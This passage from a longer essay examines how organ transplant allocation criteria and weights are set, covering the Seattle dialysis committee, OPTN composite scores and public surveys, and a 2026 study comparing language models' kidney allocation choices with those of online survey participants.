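Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed 172 British adults. Most thought patients should get priority if they were likely to take their medicines (78.6%) or drink less (76.5%). Far fewer would give priority for a lower risk of committing crimes (24.7%) or a larger expected contribution to society (21.2%). In a separate question, 91.9% of one group agreed to rank a patient like N lower, and 69.8% of another group agreed in a case like B's.

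These answers suggest that people accept behaviour as a criterion when it affects the success of the transplant, though they are less comfortable with it than with biology. The sample was small and came from an online panel. The question about B described an AI that used a genetic test to predict, with 90% accuracy, whether someone would take their medicine. Clinics have no such test, and respondents might feel differently about a prediction based on a patient's address or history of addiction.

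## Who sets the weights

People can agree on which criteria belong in a ranking without agreeing on how much each should count. With different weights, any of patients A to D could come first on the same data, so a patient who comes second may reasonably ask who chose the weights and why she should accept the result.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

In the early 1960s the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner could keep people with kidney failure alive by dialysis, but he had only a handful of machines. Doctors decided which patients were medically eligible. A second committee, seven laypeople chosen by the local medical society, then decided which of them would get treatment. The members were taught some basic kidney medicine, but nobody told them how to make the moral choice. David Robinson, who studies technology policy, tells this story in *Voices in the Code*, his book on the American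 kidney allocation algorithm. *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) quotes at length from an article he adapted from the book.

*Life* magazine described the committee in 1962 and photographed its anonymous members in shadow. They had favoured male breadwinners with children, and later reporting suggested that they had also favoured white applicants. Many readers were revolted. Two scholars wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", and accused the committee of judging people by middle-class suburban values.

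The committee lasted only a few years. Some other dialysis centres treated patients in order of arrival, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for everyone who needed it. That was extremely expensive, but it ended the rationing. Congress could not end the rationing of transplants this way, because money does not produce more donated kidneys.

Robinson admires the Seattle doctors for admitting that the choice was a moral one, when they could have passed it off as a medical judgement, and for sharing it with people outside the profession. That is a fair defence of the doctors, but not of the committee's method. The committee decided in private, so an unmarried man it turned down could not know that his lack of a family had counted against him, or argue that it should not have. Choosing seven wiser members would not have solved this problem.

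### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness", which Nyrup recommends for digital health, while studying how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover. They started from the fact that fair-minded people disagree about rationing. For example, no theory of justice has settled how much priority the sickest patients should get over those who would benefit more from treatment. People who cannot agree on the answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a fair process, which are publicity, relevance, appeal and enforcement. A reason is relevant if fair-minded people would accept that it bears on how to meet patients' needs with limited resources. Under the appeal condition, decision-makers must also be able to revise a rule when new evidence or arguments appear.

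One objection is that a fair process can still produce an unjust rule. Suppose a national board proposes to give no livers to anyone over 60, arguing that older people have already had their share of life. It publishes its reasons, invites comments, allows appeals and submits to inspection. Most commenters are under 60, and the rule passes. A 61-year-old woman who would have lived another fifteen years with a new liver then dies without one.

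Defenders can say that the relevance condition rules this out, because she could not be expected to accept such a reason. But the argument over complete lives showed that thoughtful people disagree about how much age should matter. The board's rule passes if the condition admits every reason that some thoughtful person accepts. Admitting only good reasons would require the board to know which reasons are good before it starts, which is what the process was meant to help it decide.

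The condition about revision is a better reply. When a rule and its results are published, the people who lose out under it can argue against it and may get it changed. This is less reassuring when change is slow. In 2015 a patient group objected to the five-year limit in the British liver score, and the limit was still in place more than ten years later.

A fair process for rationing can still produce an indefensible rule, just as a court can follow correct procedure and still convict an innocent person. Rationing differs in this way from a lottery, where any result is fair if the draw was fair. A fair process gives people good reason to accept one defensible rule over another, but it can't make an indefensible rule acceptable, so it needs outside limits, such as discrimination law. American kidney allocation ran into one of those limits.

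### Remaking the kidney system

Robinson read the medical literature and policy documents on the kidney system and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who had chaired the committee responsible for the algorithm. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) summarises his findings. Under the old rules, a kidney from a young donor could go to an elderly patient with few years to live, while a young patient could get an old kidney, outlive it and need another. UNOS began to rewrite the rules in 2003.

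The first idea was to rank patients by "life years from transplant", the benefit of a transplant measured over a lifetime. A 2008 proposal of this kind would have consistently put younger patients ahead. (The British liver score, which stops counting at five years, has had the opposite effect.) One critic had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. Healthy habits had made this patient's kidneys last longer, but the patient would then be older when they failed and so would rank lower on the list. Someone who believes in youngest first could answer that the extra years of health were a benefit. Still, the patient had pointed out a drawback of the rule that a table of life-years would not have shown.

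The next version, the 20/80 proposal, would have matched the best 20% of kidneys with the patients likely to live longest. The other 80% would have gone to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Older patients would have done better than under the 2008 plan. But the federal government argued that using age so explicitly broke the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes that receive federal money.

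The compromise that took effect in late 2014 kept the first part and dropped the second. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of adult patients with the longest expected survival. A score estimates that survival from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant, so age is only one factor. For most other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily, and patients who are hard to match get extra points. The designers gave up some of the life-years they had sought in return for a system that older patients and government lawyers could accept.

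Simulation made this argument possible. Analysts ran each set of rules on records of past donors and patients to forecast how many transplants each group would get. A patient could then object to the forecast for people her age without reading any code. The tools were basic. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995.

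Robinson also stresses the need for public audits and annual reports after launch, so that people who disagree about the rules can at least argue from the same figures.

He does not present the kidney story as an easy model, and his article's subheading calls the democratic approach "messy". The new system took eleven years to arrive, and in the meantime the old rules, which everyone involved wanted to replace, still decided who got each kidney. The years of meetings, modelling and drafting also cost money, an expense that a national transplant network can justify more easily than a small software firm.

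Robinson also questions who can take part. OPTN published a great deal, but he found the documents too complex to follow unaided. He says a few minutes with an insider changed his view, but most dialysis patients do not know one. He adds that public input works only within bounds set by legal and political authorities, as the fate of the 20/80 proposal showed.

People argued for years about age and race but paid less attention to the boundaries of the donation areas, although waiting times could differ as much as twentyfold between areas. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung donated just across the river in New Jersey would go to a patient there, even one who was less ill. Her lawsuit led UNOS to replace the fixed areas with circles around each donor's hospital, a bigger change to the role of geography than years of public consultation had produced.

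### From comparisons to weights

The kidney committee argued over whole proposals, but when OPTN designed the lung composite score, it asked people about the weights directly. It used the analytic hierarchy process, a method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Few people can say what percentage urgency deserves, so participants compare two criteria at a time, and the method calculates percentages from their answers.

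Suppose a committee member thinks urgency is twice as important as expected outcome, expected outcome is three times as important as waiting time, and urgency is six times as important as waiting time. Her judgments are consistent, since 2 × 3 = 6. They give weights in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%.

People are rarely this consistent. If she says that urgency is only four times as important as waiting time, no set of weights fits all three answers, and the method looks for the best compromise. For each criterion, it multiplies the three comparisons (counting 1 for the criterion against itself) and takes the cube root:

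Urgency: ∛(1 × 2 × 4) = 2.00

Expected outcome: ∛(½ × 1 × 3) = 1.14

Waiting time: ∛(¼ × ⅓ × 1) = 0.44

Dividing each figure by the total, 3.58, gives weights of 55.8%, 32.0% and 12.2%. The next table applies both sets of weights to patients A to D, with the same simplified scores as before.

| Weights in % (urgency / expected outcome / waiting time) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | **72.9** | 71.3 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
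| 55.8 / 32.0 / 12.2 | 69.9 | **70.5** | 58.2 | 63.3 |

The liver goes to B instead of A because she answered "four" rather than "six" to a question about waiting time, although neither has waited long. It is hard to believe that anyone's moral views are precise enough for that difference to decide who gets a liver.

Another problem is that averaging committee members' preferred weights can produce a result that none of them wants. If half the committee wants 60% for urgency and 30% for outcome, and the other half wants the reverse, the average is 45% for each.

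OPTN ran the lung exercise in 2020 with its expert committee and anyone in the transplant community who wanted to take part. OPTN's ethics committee reports the results in its paper on continuous distribution, which is OPTN's name for allocation by composite score.

| Criterion | Community, August to October 2020 | Lung committee, October 2020 | Score adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 17.9% | 28.5% | 25% |
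| Expected outcome | 19.4% | 12.9% | 25% |
| Under 18 | 22.3% | 31.6% | 20% |
| Hard to match | 17.8% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Distance and logistics | 9.8% | 6.3% | 10% |

Both groups wanted distance to count for far less than the 81% implied by the old rules, and that agreement is probably the most useful result. But the specialists gave urgency more than twice the weight of outcome, while the community weighted outcome slightly more than urgency. The final score gave urgency and outcome 25% each, which was more for outcome than either group had asked for.

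The final weights could differ from the survey answers because the committee also used optimisation. A person can say that urgency matters more than distance without knowing how many patients would die if distance counted for 15% instead of 10%. In optimisation, the committee first names the outcome it wants and the limits it will accept, then software searches for weights that achieve it, and a simulation checks for side effects. In OPTN's example, a committee wants the fewest deaths on the waiting list without making the system less efficient or widening the gaps between blood types.

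Imagine that the software finds three possible policies:

| Weight on distance | Deaths on the waiting list per year | Typical journey for an organ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 400 miles |
| 10% | 306 | 250 miles |
| 20% | 330 | 150 miles |

If the committee wants the fewest deaths with a typical journey of no more than 250 miles, it would choose the second policy. It can also see that the limit leads to six more deaths a year, and that a limit of 150 miles would add another 24. These numbers are invented, but real committees see trade-offs of this kind. Seeing them makes it harder to choose a weight just because it sounds reasonable. Whoever decides which results appear in the table also gains power, since a committee that never asks about short patients won't learn that a policy harms them.

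### Kidney and liver scores on hold

OPTN planned composite scores for the other organs as well. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes progress on kidneys. Minutes from OPTN (2023) show the kidney committee fine-tuning its plans with optimisation specialists from MIT, looking at children, travel distances and patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. By January 2025 the committee had weights, which *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) set out for public comment along with the goals behind the modelling.

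OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) reports that one person at a meeting said the new system closely resembled the life-years model the community had rejected years before. The same comments raised the question of whether very small differences in score should decide who gets a kidney.

In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, paused all new work on composite scores. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that the agency wanted OPTN to deal first with allocation out of sequence, which means offering an organ to someone other than the next patient on the match run. In August HRSA (2025) told OPTN that it expected the work to resume as resources allowed, and HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed that the pause would last until OPTN had corrected the problem. HRSA's official news posted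 by early November 2026 mentions no restart. American kidney allocation therefore still uses the 2014 system, with later changes such as the circles, and liver allocation still uses MELD.

There is a good case for enforcing the existing order before designing a new one, because weights have little effect if staff pass over higher-ranked patients. But the pause leaves in place rules that OPTN had spent years preparing to replace.

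### An emergency change to the lung score

The lung score was already in use. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports early results in which more patients received transplants and fewer died waiting. But allocation out of sequence had increased after the score was introduced, and in October 2025 OPTN's board told the lung committee to propose changes to reduce it.

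The minutes of a board meeting on 20 November (OPTN, 2025) describe what followed. The committee, which Hartwig chairs, had only a short time to do modelling. It found that deaths on the waiting list rose once distance counted for more than 15% of the score, and that short patients were especially vulnerable to the change. All its members were uncomfortable with changing anything, because out-of-sequence allocation of lungs was already falling towards its earlier level. But they advised, by nine votes to none with three abstentions, that a 15% weight with a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting at once. The board approved the 15% weight as an emergency measure by 30 votes to two.

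In later minutes, OPTN (2026) describes the change as a response to a directive from HRSA. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient charity, wrote to both bodies with the support of 17 other groups. It asked why they had overridden the experts and whether the public would have a say. The committee unanimously preferred not to make the change, as opponents often point out, but it also supplied the fallback that the board adopted.

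Public comment came after the new weights had taken effect in May. For part of the comment period, a website fault hid comments posted after 22 May, according to the OPTN board's June minutes (2026). A board member also asked for public data on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, and learned that staff were still building the tool. The data would help to show whether the change was working. The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation objected that OPTN had not produced rigorous evidence of either the problem or the remedy.

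OPTN only partly met Daniels and Sabin's conditions. It published the weights, the minutes and a reason, and the measure lapses after a year unless the board confirms it. But OPTN did not publish its reason before the measure took effect, which would have let critics find a mistake before it harmed anyone. Skipping that step makes sense when delay would lead to deaths, but here the problem was shrinking. The board's best argument was that the improvement might not last, since hospitals may have behaved better only because HRSA was watching. That was a reason to act, but it hardly required a vote within weeks.

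Some of the comments on OPTN's proposal contain real argument. In May, Neeraj Sinha stressed the loss of fairness under the new weights. In June, after reading other people's comments, he wrote that the extra weight on distance might be right because it could weaken the incentive to keep patients on the list until they are extremely ill. Many of the opposing comments share whole paragraphs because the Lung Transplant Foundation had offered supporters a one-minute template, which nearly 350 people used before the deadline. These comments show that many patients and relatives were worried, but a board can't learn much about the right weights by counting comments.

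### Asking the public about AI

An opinion survey can reach people who would never attend a hearing. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023), Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, who also studied attitudes to predicted behaviour, asked 172 British adults whether AI should help to allocate livers. They recruited 200 people through the online platform Prolific and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. Participants read short explanations and answered mostly on seven-point scales.

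About 69% of respondents found AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84% for medicine in general. Most expected AI to be more consistent than people (89%) and less biased (82%). But 73% thought it less likely to consider the details of a case, and 62% agreed that it would dehumanise health care. When respondents divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability (whether people can understand how the decision was made) and empathy.

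That ranking seems to count against the publicity condition, but some philosophers argue that an allocation cannot be fair unless people can get an explanation. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a patient might not care how a model calculates her chance of survival and still want to know that survival counts for half her score. The survey had no separate questions about the calculation and the weight.

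The researchers also asked where an AI system should get its values. About 41% wanted it to learn from past human decisions, 35% wanted people to program specific objectives, and the rest were neutral. Learning from past decisions avoids the need to agree on weights, but the system also learns the biases in those decisions, and it cannot give a neglected group better access unless someone programs it to. Either way, 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the system.

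Half the participants rated 13 possible criteria for a human committee, and half rated them for an AI system. The two groups gave almost the same answers. Most participants wanted urgency, survival and life-years gained to count and wanted gender and social disadvantage left out.

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues think that support like this, if larger studies confirm it, would give AI in liver allocation democratic legitimacy. That claim is too strong, because participants said which criteria should matter but not how much. Their answers would fit almost any of the weightings that put A, B, C or D first. The researchers also never asked participants to choose between AI and a human decision-maker, and they admit that this may have made the answers more favourable. They chose the sample size to fit their time and budget, 88% of participants were white, and the answers were probably first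 reactions to a complicated subject. Even so, it matters that about one person in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were involved, because a fall of that size would lead to many deaths.

### How AI developers set values

Companies that build chatbots also rely on pairwise comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. In the work OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors compared answers according to the company's instructions, and any two of them agreed roughly 73% of the time.

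The contractors' work only partly resembles the lung exercise. OPTN's participants compared criteria, which produced a short list of percentages that a patient can read and dispute. The contractors compared finished answers, so any preference they had for tact over bluntness was spread across the model's parameters, where nobody can look up its weight. Where they disagreed, training produced some compromise that perhaps none of them would have chosen.

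Published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec make the intended priorities visible, which is a clear improvement. Some developers have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. This project is the closest counterpart to the OPTN's community exercise, although the company remained free to ignore the outcome. Other researchers try to learn moral preferences from individuals' choices, including those about kidney allocation.

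Daniels and Sabin's conditions apply to private companies too, since they grew out of work on private insurers. Appeal is the hardest condition for companies to meet. Holman knew which rule was keeping her from getting a lung and whom to sue, but a job applicant whom a model ranks low may not know that a model was used.

A body that controls a single list could copy much of what OPTN did. A city that ranks applicants for subsidised flats, for example, could ask tenants and applicants to compare criteria, run several sets of weights on last year's applications, and publish who would have been housed under each. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no such list. It can't count the people its choices affect, and it has no single outcome to forecast, such as deaths among waiting patients.

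Speed is also a problem, because a company may replace a model several times before OPTN can revise one score. One part of the emergency procedure for lungs would suit this pace. A developer that has to settle a question of values quickly could publish the decision with an expiry date and let it lapse unless an outside body confirms it after hearing objections.

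## Whether AI systems judge kidney cases as people do

Researchers can show people pairs of patients and work out from their choices how much each criterion counts, rather than asking directly. A group centred on Duke University has used this method to study kidney allocation since 2016. John Dickerson, who took part in some of these studies, later worked with three Penn State University researchers and used the same survey data to test whether chatbots choose as people do.

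### Swapping donors

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would give them one but is not a match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. Suppose Anna has blood type A and her husband, who wants to donate, has type B. Ben has type B and his sister, who wants to donate, has type A. Anna's husband can give a kidney to Ben, and Ben's sister can give one to Anna. Three or four pairs can also trade in a loop. Surgeons do all the operations in a loop at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own relative has a kidney. Having to operate simultaneously keeps the loops short.

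Finding the combination of loops that helps the most patients is too hard by hand in a large pool, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms. Sometimes two combinations help the same number of patients. If Carl, who also has type B, joins with a type A donor, either Ben or Carl can trade with Anna's husband, but not both. Two people get a kidney either way, and which two may depend on technical details of the software.

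Most exchanges also give some matches extra weight, for example if the patient once donated an organ. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues write in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) that committees often set these weights ad hoc and that the result is opaque. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people's judgments could break the ties instead.

### From 28 choices to a set of weights

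They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name four traits that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health problems that people are thought to control, such as those linked to diet or drug use, came second (53 to 5), and other health problems came third (44 to 9). Having dependants was a distant fourth (18 to 5).

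The researchers then reduced the top three traits to two options each. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These options gave eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Each of 289 new participants chose who should get the kidney in all 28 pairs.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Estimated score |
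|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives every profile a score *p* so that, as nearly as possible:

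Chance that a person chooses profile *i* over profile *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

For the top two profiles this is 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%. The scores measure how widely people share a preference, not how strong it is. If everyone thought one patient very slightly more deserving, everyone would choose that patient, and the gap in scores would be enormous. So although the first profile's score is more than four times the second's, people do not necessarily think the first patient's life matters four times as much.

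Freedman and colleagues recognised this and used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. Because nobody in the survey had compared two patients with three, a loop that saves three is always chosen over one that saves two, whoever the patients are.

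The researchers tested the method in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every profile had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match anyway.

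Even a tie-breaker could decide whether a 70-year-old with type O blood ever gets a transplant. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed. This makes the method less fragile than a composite score, where a small change in one weight can put a different patient first. But it still needs people to have a settled order of preference, and later experiments by some of the same researchers cast doubt on whether they do.

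### When people would rather flip a coin

Freedman's participants had to choose one of the two patients. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. Two groups on Mechanical Turk judged the same 15 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of child dependants. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin.

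The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%. If people chose the coin only when two patients seemed equal to them, the group without that option should have split evenly in those cases, and the more popular patient should have won about 77% of its choices. The actual figure was 83%. Ignoring the coin votes instead gives 89%, which doesn't match either.

For one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Of the 62 who could flip a coin instead, 35 did, and only 22 picked that patient. A researcher who saw only the forced answers would report a 90% consensus, when most people apparently preferred to leave it to chance. McElfresh and colleagues give a similar example, in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most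 would flip a coin if they could.

In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for the coin flips. Some people seemed to flip when the patients were too similar, and others when both patients had a strong claim. No explanation fitted everyone, and 26 of the 132 people never flipped. The reasons matter for policy because they call for different responses. Someone who thinks two claims are equal is in effect asking for a lottery, but someone who doesn't want to be responsible for a death may be content to let a doctor or a rule decide.

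### Changed answers and changed reasons

People also change their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave the same people kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs of patients in each session were repeated every time, with the patients and their traits in a different order so that participants would be less likely to notice.

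When nearly everyone agreed about a case, people almost never changed their answer. Three cases in the second study were harder. In one of them, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and could work ten hours a week after the transplant, has two elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work 30 hours a week, has one dependant, has waited seven years and is overweight. Patient A was favoured in 63% of answers, and participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time on average. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time.

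Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult.

Changes in people's answers between sessions matter more for a system that learns from one surgeon or a small committee than for one that learns from a survey of several hundred people. In a large survey, many of the individual changes would cancel out, and Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether the group's overall preference was unstable. A system that learns from only a few people could learn what they happened to think on a particular day. The researchers did find that models fitted to different sessions from the same person made different predictions.

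Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* about how they decided which patient should receive a kidney. Some gave the patients points for each favourable trait, much as a composite score does. Others ignored most traits to make the choice manageable. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, a person might value life expectancy highly up to ten extra years and hardly at all after that. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their decisions, some because they wanted to know more about the patients.

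Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they show that two people can choose the same patient for different reasons. A model that predicts both choices correctly may then be wrong about a new case in which those reasons favor different patients. Thresholds are easier to handle because a score can include curves and cut-offs, as the American lung score does. But someone has to know to include them, and people's choices alone may not reveal that they are needed.

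### Nine language models and one kidney

In 2025, four researchers used these surveys to test nine large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' answers with those that Freedman, McElfresh, Boerstler and their colleagues had collected from people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

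In the first test, each model judged 14 of McElfresh's pairs 60 times. When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly chose as people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices were much less predictable when the patients differed only in dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

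The second test repeated Freedman's 28 comparisons. All the models agreed with people about the two highest-ranked and the two lowest-ranked profiles. The differences were in the middle, where a young patient who drank heavily competed with an old one who rarely drank. The table shows how often each middle profile won its comparisons.

| Profile | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 |
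|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, frequent drinker, healthy | 63% | 60% | 72% | 43% |
| 70, rare drinker, healthy | 56% | 58% | 47% | 68% |
| 30, frequent drinker, cancer in remission | 44% | 42% | 53% | 34% |
| 70, rare drinker, cancer in remission | 36% | 41% | 31% | 51% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles in the same order as people did. DeepSeek-R1 ranked every young patient above every old one, in effect giving age strict priority. Llama 3.3 did the same with drinking, ranking every rare drinker above every frequent drinker. People usually put age before drinking but made exceptions, such as ranking a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

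The third test used Boerstler's cases. The models made the same choices as people when nearly everyone agreed, but in contested cases most models often went against the majority. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and the number of hours a patient could work, and less to waiting time and obesity. The models also tended to choose against a patient with a serious criminal record, whatever else was in that patient's favor.

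These disagreements are too systematic to be due to chance, but they do not clearly show that the models were wrong. In one of Boerstler's contested cases, people split 53% to 47%, and the same person often gave a different answer on another day. A model that picks the less popular patient in that case makes the same choice as nearly half the participants.

### Too sure of the answer

Dickerson and colleagues were more concerned that each model's answers hardly varied. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. The eight models in the corresponding table departed from their own usual choices in 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of answers. The table leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose answers elsewhere in the paper imply a rate of 6% or 7%.

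A sceptic could object that this compares one model asked 60 times with dozens of different people, and that a single person would also be fairly consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users will consult the same model, so its answers replace those of a whole population. That is a good reason to worry about one company's model advising thousands of people. But the harm comes from confident answers that hide how much people disagree, not from consistency itself. A patient would rightly be angry if her place on a waiting list depended on a random draw inside a chatbot, and OPTN's published formulas give the same answer every time.

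When offered a coin flip, which people had chosen about 30% of the time, the models rarely took it, and several never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. Other wordings of the option, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", made little difference overall.

The models' answers were also less stable than the repetition suggests. In the main tests, each model could see its earlier answers. When the researchers removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first without exception. Showing the 14 pairs in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in six of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences on these pairs stayed the same through all such changes. So a model can give the same answer 60 times and a different one when someone reorders the questions.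 This instability is worse than a person's change of mind because whoever writes the prompt can influence the result without knowing it.

### Training the models on human choices

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to make models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 30 choices from each of 132 people in McElfresh's larger survey. The researchers tested four smaller open models on ten other choices by the same people.

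The best result came from Qwen3, a model with 14 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when people chose between two patients, and from 45% to 66% when they could also flip a coin. This is a large gain from fewer than 4,000 examples. But a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same data, reached 78% and 64%. For predicting choices based on three numbers, the decision tree is about as accurate, and its rules are easy to read.

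Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. The models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not in which cases. Such a model could be a worse adviser than one that never flips a coin, because a doctor might take a flip as a sign that a case is unusually hard.

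Larger models did no better when the researchers simply showed them examples. Each model saw 20 of a person's choices and had to predict the next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82%, so the examples evidently contained enough information to predict a person's choices much better than the language models did.

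Companies released these models in 2024 and the first half of 2025 and have since brought out much stronger ones. Dickerson and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2025, but it became news only in September 2026, after they had presented it at a conference. A model from late 2026 may not favour light drinkers or avoid flipping a coin. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest of the nine, matched people's order of priorities and was the least affected by changes to the prompt, though it is only one model and was still much more decisive than people are. The tests are cheap to repeat, and anyone who wants to use a newer model for such advice should run them on that model, with the wording that its users will see.

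### Who the people were

The human participants were members of the public who answer online surveys for small payments, but some news coverage misdescribed them. The headline of Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) set AI against "a human doctor", and Montor (2026), in *Greffe de rein, l'IA ne tranche pas comme les médecins*, reported that the researchers had compared the models with health professionals. The press release from Penn State University, where Hosseini works, correctly describes the participants as having "no specified medical training" (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*).

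The difference matters because doctors might well answer differently. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists seemed to put patients' health first and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. They cite another study in which ethicists, health professionals and the public favoured significantly different allocation policies. So a model that disagrees with these survey answers might still agree with doctors.

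The participants do not represent the public well either. In McElfresh's first study, 68% were men, 82% were white and the average age was 35. All three sets of human data come from the same network of researchers, who used similar questions and the same kinds of website. Dickerson and colleagues accept that people in other cultures may have different priorities.

### Public opinion, professional rules or neither

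Dickerson and colleagues count a model as misaligned when it departs from what the survey participants chose. This is a reasonable way to measure a difference, but a good system would not necessarily choose as the participants did. The published criteria for American kidney allocation do not include drinking or dependants. In seven of the 14 pairs that the models judged, the patients differ only in one or both of those traits. A system that followed the published criteria would treat all seven pairs as ties and would look badly misaligned by the survey's standard.

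Dependants are the clearest example. Most participants favoured the patient with more of them, as the Seattle dialysis committee favoured fathers in the 1960s. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for the patient with fewer dependants is odd and hard to defend. But the public's preference makes a patient's survival depend on whether someone else needs them, and the backlash against the Seattle committee is a reason to be wary of that criterion.

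There is a serious case for using public opinion, because donated organs come from the public and people may stop donating if the rules seem unfair. Freedman and colleagues also point out that doctors have no special insight into whether a parent should come before a childless patient. But these surveys are a weak measure of public opinion. Half of the answers to Boerstler's contested cases took about seven seconds or less. The method for choosing traits can also let in some that most people would reject. In Freedman's first survey, nine people said a criminal record should count and four said it should not, so the trait passed the initial test of having more supporters than opponents. It dropped out only because other traits were more popular. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked British adults directly, only about a quarter wanted to give priority to patients with a lower risk of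 committing crimes.

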